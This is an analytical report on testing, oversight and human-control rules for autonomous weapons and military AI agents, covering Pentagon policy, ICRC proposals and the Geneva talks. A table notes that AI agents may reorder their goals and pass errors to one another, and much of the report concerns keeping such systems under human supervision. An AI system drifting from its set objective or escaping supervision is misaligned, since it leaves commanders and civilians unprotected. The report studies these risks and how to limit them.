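An incident can be reported only if somebody notices it. If people recognise only one failure in five, 3,000 uses without a report support an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. People may recognise an even smaller share of failures in strikes on people, as the Kabul case suggests. An incident repository also needs to record how often soldiers used each weapon, because ten reports from 100 uses call for a very different response than ten from 100,000.

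### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues examined why test results may be a poor guide to how a system performs in service. They reviewed 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They found that these practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken.

The paper considers agents that assist commanders and their staffs. In June 2026, for example, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, software that will scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options. The paper excludes older kinds of machine learning, such as a drone's perception model, but most of the assumptions matter for weapons too. The last column of the table applies them to an autonomous weapon used near people.

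| Assumption | Why it weakens for an AI agent | Effect of people on a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each | The agent combines tools and steps in new ways | Movements that look alike can require opposite responses |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses its own sources | People decide what the sensors detect |
| Connections to other systems stay fixed | New tools, agents or allies join later | Little |
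| Repeated trials are independent and comparable | Each step depends on earlier ones, and results vary | Participants learn from earlier trials |
| Evidence stays valid until a declared change | The agent's memory builds up | Enemies and civilians change their habits |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its goals | Little, if the target profile stays the same |
| Parts behave the same once combined | Agents pass errors to one another | Operators act differently when working with a machine |
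| An operator can supervise the system | The agent is fast and hard to understand | Operators tire, lose track or trust it too much |

Human behaviour therefore weakens six of the eight assumptions. The assumptions about inputs, lasting evidence and supervision would fail near people even if a weapon's software were simple and never changed. Replacing learned software with hand-written rules would make a weapon easier to analyse, but enemies could still change their behaviour after the test.

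Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support broad claims about how an agent will behave, but could support narrower ones, such as that it stays within certain limits on a particular task. They also recommend that test evidence have an expiry condition and that a named person be responsible for whatever remains uncertain. The expiry condition is especially useful for weapons. An army might decide, for example, that the results of a detection test lapse after 60 days or as soon as the enemy adopts a new kind of camouflage.

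The researchers based their conclusions on documents and interviews with about a dozen experts. They did not test any agents, and they note that classified programmes may use better methods than those publicly documented.

### Why weekly updates outrun the evidence

Frequent updates help a weapon keep up with changes in enemy behaviour, but each update makes earlier test results less relevant. Engineers can usually identify which part of a program a small change to ordinary code will affect, but retraining a neural network can change its answers anywhere, including in cases it used to get right. The simulated runner, for example, got worse against its normal opponent after retraining.

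To show from scratch that each weekly version has a failure rate below 0.1%, testers would need 3,000 trials without a failure every week, or about 18 an hour, day and night. If they can run only 50 live trials a week, they can show only that each version fails less than about 6% of the time. By the end of a four-week test, the tested version would be four versions out of date.

Testers can still use stored recordings, running each new version of the system on them overnight and checking whether its outputs have changed. Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, giving it and the current version the same sample of real inputs, and measuring how much their behaviour differs. Another of their suggestions is to approve a limited range of changes in advance, as regulators already do for some medical software.

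Recordings are a good test of a perception model but a weaker test of a policy that moves the weapon. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the recording does not show what its camera would have seen next or how the people in the street would have reacted.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires further testing after changes to a system. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, would require it after significant software updates or when the environment changes. The second condition matters because changes in people's behaviour can make old test evidence useless even when the software stays the same. It would be difficult to apply, since changes in how soldiers hide or civilians flee are not numbered and recorded as software updates are.

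An AI agent's behaviour can also change between software updates. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. The picture it gives each new officer mixes its guesses with observations, and those guesses influence what it does later. Because the software version hasn't changed since the test, nothing prompts anyone to repeat it.

### Who checks the tests

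In the United States, the armed services run most weapons tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983, oversees them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office, which he said would save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

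GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's watchdog, shows that the number had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team, which would presumably oversee ground robots, had recovered least, going from 19 posts to four and then five. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

The office's remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also worried that the services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route in February 2026 were on the office's list.

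The budget may shrink as well. The Department of War's (formerly the Defense Department's) *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in 2027, down two thirds from $336.1 million in 2026, while the department's total request for research, development and testing rises from $210 billion to $344 billion. Congress can change these figures. The Senate committee's draft would add to the office's work by requiring it to check autonomous weapons against "adaptive adversaries". The draft would also give "some test and evaluation authorities" to a proposed new command for robotic forces, a Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026), so a command that wants the weapons would help to judge them.

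The services can still test systems after the cuts, and some of the office's work may have been redundant, as Hegseth argued. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that fielding might speed up but feared losing an independent check. Independence matters most when testing how systems cope with unpredictable people, because a programme manager who chooses the test scenarios can easily leave out the difficult ones without meaning to mislead anyone.

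Outsiders also have less information about testing. In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a security measure. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still online on August 17, although the links were gone, and published copies.

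NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI requires project teams to assess and manage risks from design to disposal. Neither sets a general maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials with people who are free to improvise. Russia and China publish much less about how they test, so it is hard to tell whether their standards are lower or just secret.

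### Learning in combat

Ukraine has gone furthest in testing weapons at the front. In July 2025 Brave1, its government-backed defence technology organisation, invited foreign companies to send new weapons for Ukrainian troops to try in combat and then report on.

There is a strong case for deploying a system before testing is complete. Real enemies behave in ways that no test range can reproduce, and they may have changed their methods by the time a long test ends. An army that waited for the level of proof Sifakis describes would never deploy the system. Delay also leads to more deaths. If a new drone would save 20 soldiers a month, 120 soldiers it could have saved would die during a six-month test.

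The main objection is that other people bear much of the risk. Suppose an army uses a weapon with a 3% error rate in 1,000 attacks a month. About 30 attacks will go wrong in the first month, and some of the victims may be civilians who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Browne and Bailey accept that extensive testing slows deployment but think the consequences of failure in combat justify the delay.

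Combat also provides poor feedback about civilians. A pilot learns within seconds whether a drone hit a truck, but may never learn who was in it. Engineers who retrain a weapon on such feedback will make it better at hitting trucks, but not necessarily better at avoiding those it should not hit.

Learning in combat is much easier to defend over a line of trenches with no civilians than in a town. Most errors at the trenches are missed soldiers or wasted drones, though friendly troops and soldiers trying to surrender are still at risk.

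Armies can get some of the benefit of testing targeting software in combat without letting it decide whether to attack. The software can run in the background on a drone flown by a human pilot, recording what it would have attacked but unable to fire. Carmakers have tested driving software in a similar way. Analysts can then compare the software's choices with the pilot's and, where possible, with what investigators later find on the ground. The recordings show how real people react to a real armed drone. An army at war would have to spare analysts to review them, and it would learn nothing about flights on which the radio link failed unless it recovered the drone.

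## Which rules on human control exist, and which failures would they prevent?

No test covers everything people might do near a weapon, so governments also make rules about who must approve an attack and where a weapon may search for targets. Some of these rules protect people even when the software misinterprets their behaviour, but others help only if someone notices the mistake in time.

### What the Pentagon requires

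The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both weapons that select their own targets and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, but it excludes mines.

The phrase allows a commander to exercise judgement by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds targets by itself, without a person approving each attack. The US government told the Geneva expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible word because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying the phrase when it revised the directive. CNAS (2023) pointed out that the phrase is central to the American position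 at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

Other, more specific parts of the directive require testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against enemies who adapt. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A modified version needs new approval if its software, targets, surroundings or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. A drone approved only for use in trenches would presumably need new approval if it were adapted for use in a town.

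Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks. Another covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In both cases the targets must be "materiel", which means equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the first exemption. If Country A had the same rules, its uncrewed ship in the disputed strait could qualify for the second, provided an operator supervised it, because a frigate presumably counts as materiel even with 150 sailors on board. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

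Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too. The definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers weapons that attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" an operator has selected. A drone that flies the last stretch to a truck its pilot has selected clearly qualifies. The case is less clear if the operator selects "the soldiers in that trench" and the software picks one of them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions.

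### What the Senate committee would add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and spell out what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

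O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the draft defense bill includes much of a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, who wants humans to keep authority over lethal force. The draft would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not to help choose nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

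The record-keeping requirement could be the most useful addition. After the strikes in Iraq that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, US Central Command could not establish what its Maven software had contributed. Investigators could use good records to find this out if the requirement also covered software that only recommends targets. The right to intervene is less useful without enough time to use it, and none of the requirements the Arms Control Association lists sets a minimum time.

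### British and Chinese policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence's policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. The policy is therefore close to the American one, although it sounds stricter. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

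China has called for a ban on only a very narrow class of autonomous weapon. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks lists five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, operates without human control for its whole task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in use until its abilities exceed what people expected. China considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if people keep control of them and can suspend them at any time.

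If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost no weapon qualifies. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could stop it, but there is no sign that its software learned during the flight. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch. China publishes little about the rules its own forces follow, so it is hard to know whether those rules are stricter than its diplomatic position.

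### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, describes three types of control. An army can limit the weapon itself, for example by restricting its targets, search area and operating time. It can control the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. It can also have people supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary. Boulanin and colleagues argue that an army needs a combination of these controls, and that a user must have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects.

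The ICRC wants a treaty that would turn such controls into law. Its "two-tier" approach would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest (ICRC, 2026). One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC thinks this would probably include complex swarms and weapons whose software keeps learning after activation. The other ban would cover weapons that target people.

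The argument for both bans starts from the user's legal duties. In the ICRC's view, someone who switches on an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it might make will be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it operates. This is feasible if the weapon searches for warships in an otherwise empty sea, but much harder if it searches for people, who may surrender before it strikes.

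The ICRC would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries troops for one day is a military target only because of its use, and it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon finds it. The ICRC would also limit the area, duration and number of strikes, allow use only where there are no civilians, and require human supervision.

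A ban on targeting people would not protect everyone. Under such a ban, a weapon limited to military vehicles could still attack the abandoned army truck in which the villagers are fleeing. Article 36, a British campaign organisation, supports a ban in its briefing *Targeting people* (2019) but considers it insufficient by itself.

Blanchard and colleagues warned that the ban on unpredictable weapons is hard to draft. It would exclude almost any learned software used near people if read strictly, and very little if read loosely.

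### Which measures prevent which failures

The table gives rough judgements about six measures. It assumes that the army obeys the rule and that the radio link works.

| Measure | Unfamiliar behaviour | Deliberate deception | Misread surrender | Operator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Helps, given a clear view and enough time | Helps against crude tricks, less against good decoys | Helps a lot if the person watches until impact | Adds a new source of error |
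| A supervisor can stop the weapon | Helps if the supervisor notices in time | Helps a little | Helps if the supervisor notices in time | Can correct a colleague's mistake, but may add another |
| Only military objects as targets | Protects most people on foot, but not civilians in an army truck | Decoys and camouflage still work | Protects soldiers on foot, but not a tank crew | Prevents orders to attack people |
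| Small area, short time, few shots | Limits the number of errors | Limits wasted shots | Limits the number of deaths | Limits the damage, unless the area is wrong |
| No civilians in the area | Protects civilians who stay out | Helps little | Does not help | Protects civilians, unless the area is wrong |
| Self-deactivation | Helps only after the set time | Helps only after the set time | Helps only after the set time | Stops lost or forgotten weapons |

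No single measure deals with all four kinds of failure. Measures that rely on a person's attention can prevent the widest range of mistakes, but they are also the most likely to fail when people are tired or hurried. Limits on targets, area and time are cruder, but they don't depend on anyone noticing that something is wrong.

The attack in Zaporizhzhia would have broken at least three of the ICRC's proposed restrictions, since the target was a petrol station, civilians were present and nobody could supervise the drone. Any one of them would have prevented the deaths if Russia had followed it.

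### Approval that takes twenty seconds

Requiring a person to approve each attack works best when that person can wait and watch. In Ukraine, operators understood a cardboard sign offering surrender, which a weapon's software might not have recognised. But Americans watched Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul for about eight hours and still mistook him for a bomber.

Most approvals are much quicker than that. In the earlier example of a town, the software marked 68 people as fighters, most of them wrongly. An operator who spent five minutes on each would need five hours and 40 minutes. Some Israeli officers said they spent 20 seconds on each target from the Lavender system. At that speed, the whole list would take about 23 minutes. A commander who wants results within the hour will get quick approvals, and automation bias then makes it likely that operators will approve many of the software's mistakes.

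The American directive can give this hurried operator too much weight as a safeguard. A weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if a person selects every target, even if they spend only 20 seconds on each. A weapon that chooses among warships in an empty stretch of sea may need the review, although it is probably less dangerous to civilians.

A better rule would specify what the operator must do. It could require the operator to look at current video of the target, check for any sign of surrender, and approve no more than 12 attacks an hour. This would slow the attacks, and commanders would object to the delay in a battle. It would also have done little to protect Ahmadi, because current video supported the watchers' mistaken belief.

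A stop button needs a similar rule that gives the operator time to press it. Designers could make the weapon announce its target and wait 30 seconds before attacking. The delay matters little if the target is a parked truck, but a gun defending a ship against a missile can't wait that long. The ICRC argues that an army cannot skip precautions because its weapon is fast. The law may require the army to use a slower weapon, when feasible, if that would let someone cancel the attack and spare civilians.

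### Why limits on place and target depend less on predicting people

Suppose a drone searches for enemy trucks along roads that civilians also use. Let d be the number of civilian vehicles it encounters per square kilometre per hour, A the area in square kilometres, t the search time in hours, and e the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly attacks. If it has enough ammunition, the expected number of wrong attacks is:

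d · A · t · e

If d is 0.4 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, the drone would encounter 20 of them while searching ten square kilometres for five hours. If e, the share it wrongly attacks, is 5%, it would make one wrong attack. If drivers start behaving in unfamiliar ways and e rises to 40%, it would make eight.

If the commander limits the search to one square kilometre and half an hour, the drone encounters 0.2 civilian vehicles on average. It then makes an average of 0.01 wrong attacks when e is 5% and 0.08 when e is 40%. Even if it attacked every civilian vehicle it encountered, the average would be only 0.2. The commander can therefore be fairly sure that the drone will do little harm without knowing how drivers will behave.

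The limit still depends partly on what people do, because an evacuation could raise d tenfold. A limit on ammunition holds however people behave. A drone with one warhead can make at most one wrong attack, although that attack could kill a whole family.

Limits on targets also reduce harm, because a weapon that detects only large metal objects with a warship's radar signature is not designed to react to a man who raises his hands or starts running. Engineers still have to get the target profile right. Patriot's computer was supposed to detect missiles, but it misidentified a Tornado jet as one.

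An operator can also enter the wrong limits. In Afghanistan in December 2001, Vernon Loeb reported in The Washington Post in 2002, an American air controller changed the battery in a GPS receiver just before an airstrike. When the device restarted, it showed his own position instead of the target's, and a bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. An autonomous weapon limited to a small area around those coordinates would have searched for targets among friendly troops.

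Keeping civilians away from a weapon requires their cooperation as well as accurate coordinates. An army can fence off a minefield or warn ships to avoid part of the sea, but families may cross the fence to reach a well, and refugees may never hear the warning. Keeping friendly forces away can protect them too. In 2003, commanders could have routed returning jets away from the Patriot batteries, which would have protected the Tornado even though its identification equipment was broken.

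Self-deactivation reduces harm after the fighting has moved on. A 1996 agreement on mines gives an idea of what armies can achieve. Of the mines that must switch themselves off, it requires at least 90% to self-destruct within 30 days and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. In a field of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, and up to ten could still work after 120. A small drone's battery has a similar effect within an hour or so, but neither mechanism protects anyone while the weapon is still active.

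### What these limits cost an army

Cutting the search area and time also cuts the number of enemy trucks the drone will find. If there are 0.2 enemy trucks per square kilometre per hour, the drone will encounter an average of ten on the long search and 0.1 on the short one. The army would need 100 short searches to find as many targets. It would miss far fewer targets if a scout had just seen a convoy enter the square kilometre being searched. Tight limits therefore suit an army with good reconnaissance better than one that sends drones to look for any target they can find.

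Limits on target type would seriously restrict armies in Ukraine, because under the ICRC's proposals autonomous weapons could not attack infantry advancing on foot or the civilian vehicles that both armies use. Armies could still attack both with piloted drones, so the limits would mainly matter when jamming breaks the link between pilot and drone. But jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones.

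An enemy can also exploit a limit it knows about. If autonomous drones attack only military trucks, soldiers will have another reason to travel in civilian vans. Civilians in similar vans could then be at greater risk from piloted drones. A limit on targeting people would encourage the enemy to attack on foot.

The ICRC replies that earlier bans on weapons used against people did not stop armies from developing similar weapons against vehicles and equipment. For example, states banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC also argues that its limits largely match existing practice, but this was more convincing before armed forces began to use drones that pick out soldiers by themselves, as Ukraine reportedly did near Bakhmut. The ICRC's best precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before anyone had used such weapons in war. It may be too late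 to do the same with drones.

Limits on what a weapon may target are also hard to verify. Inspectors can recognise an anti-personnel mine by looking at it, but a drone limited to attacking tanks and one that attacks people may differ only in their software. An army could remove the limit with an update a few minutes before a battle.

### When the radio link fails

If the radio link is lost, operators can no longer approve or supervise what the weapon does. Limits stored in the weapon continue to work, though jamming may also disrupt the satellite signals a drone uses to stay inside its area. A time limit would still work, because a timer needs neither the radio link nor satellite signals.

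An army has to decide in advance what a weapon should do if it loses contact with its operator. The safest rule for civilians is to stop attacking, but an enemy could then defeat a whole fleet of drones with a jammer. If the weapon instead keeps searching for targets, jamming removes human supervision, probably at the busiest moment of the battle.

A rule between these two would let the weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen but not look for another. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required this of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. Under this rule, a drone could keep attacking the truck that a Ukrainian pilot clicked on for the last few seconds, but nobody could call off the attack if two villagers climbed out. The current directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to stop the attack or get further instructions if they can't stay within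 their limits. A drone with no link can't receive instructions, so it would have to stop.

Engineers can also make the link between pilot and drone harder to jam. Both sides in Ukraine fly many drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The pilot keeps a clear picture and can turn the drone away at the last moment. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it won't suit every mission. But it sometimes lets an army use a human-controlled weapon despite jamming, instead of an autonomous one.

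### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. From 2023, the expert group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript.

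The text under discussion called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). It also included a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. But the ICRC complained in August that the July draft had no ban on targeting people, and that negotiators had removed an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The draft therefore lacked two of the measures that depend least on predicting human behaviour, and relied more heavily on human judgement and on requirements that a weapon be "adequately predictable and reliable".

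The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the 128 member states decide by consensus, and that several military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

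The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty bans. Russia raised procedural objections, argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and referred to its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. These states argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting.

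Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia says, and the ICRC derives many of its proposals from it. But states disagree about what the law requires of these weapons, and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would settle some of those disagreements in advance. Soldiers would also find such a rule easier to follow than a general duty to use judgement.

Support for a treaty is broad. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025). By the review conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though this is a looser category. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate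 mandate.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. Members could also leave later. Al-Monitor reports that some European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

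### The American and Chinese accounts of their talks

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, both governments wrote in their published accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

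Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, it would rule out very little. People were involved in the Zaporizhzhia attack, because they chose the petrol station and launched the drones. To prevent such an attack, an agreement would have to specify which decisions people must make and what they must know when they make them. The talks may be more useful for avoiding escalation. After an earlier summit in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Country A's leaders would have needed such a channel after their ship fired on the frigate.

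### A new command for autonomous warfare

While diplomats discuss limits on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon is organising to use many more of them. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new command on September 30, 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command and would bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

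*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a November 30 memo. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command should reach initial operating capability by October 1. Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo says that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

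The command's approved mission is to help the armed forces and industry "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned weapons and to win the "cost exchange" with an enemy. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention human judgement, though Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command as it does to the rest of the department. A single headquarters could make the rules easier to apply by setting common limits and training for every service. The command will also be under pressure to field large numbers of weapons quickly. It is due to start operating more than a year before the Geneva group's mandate ends.
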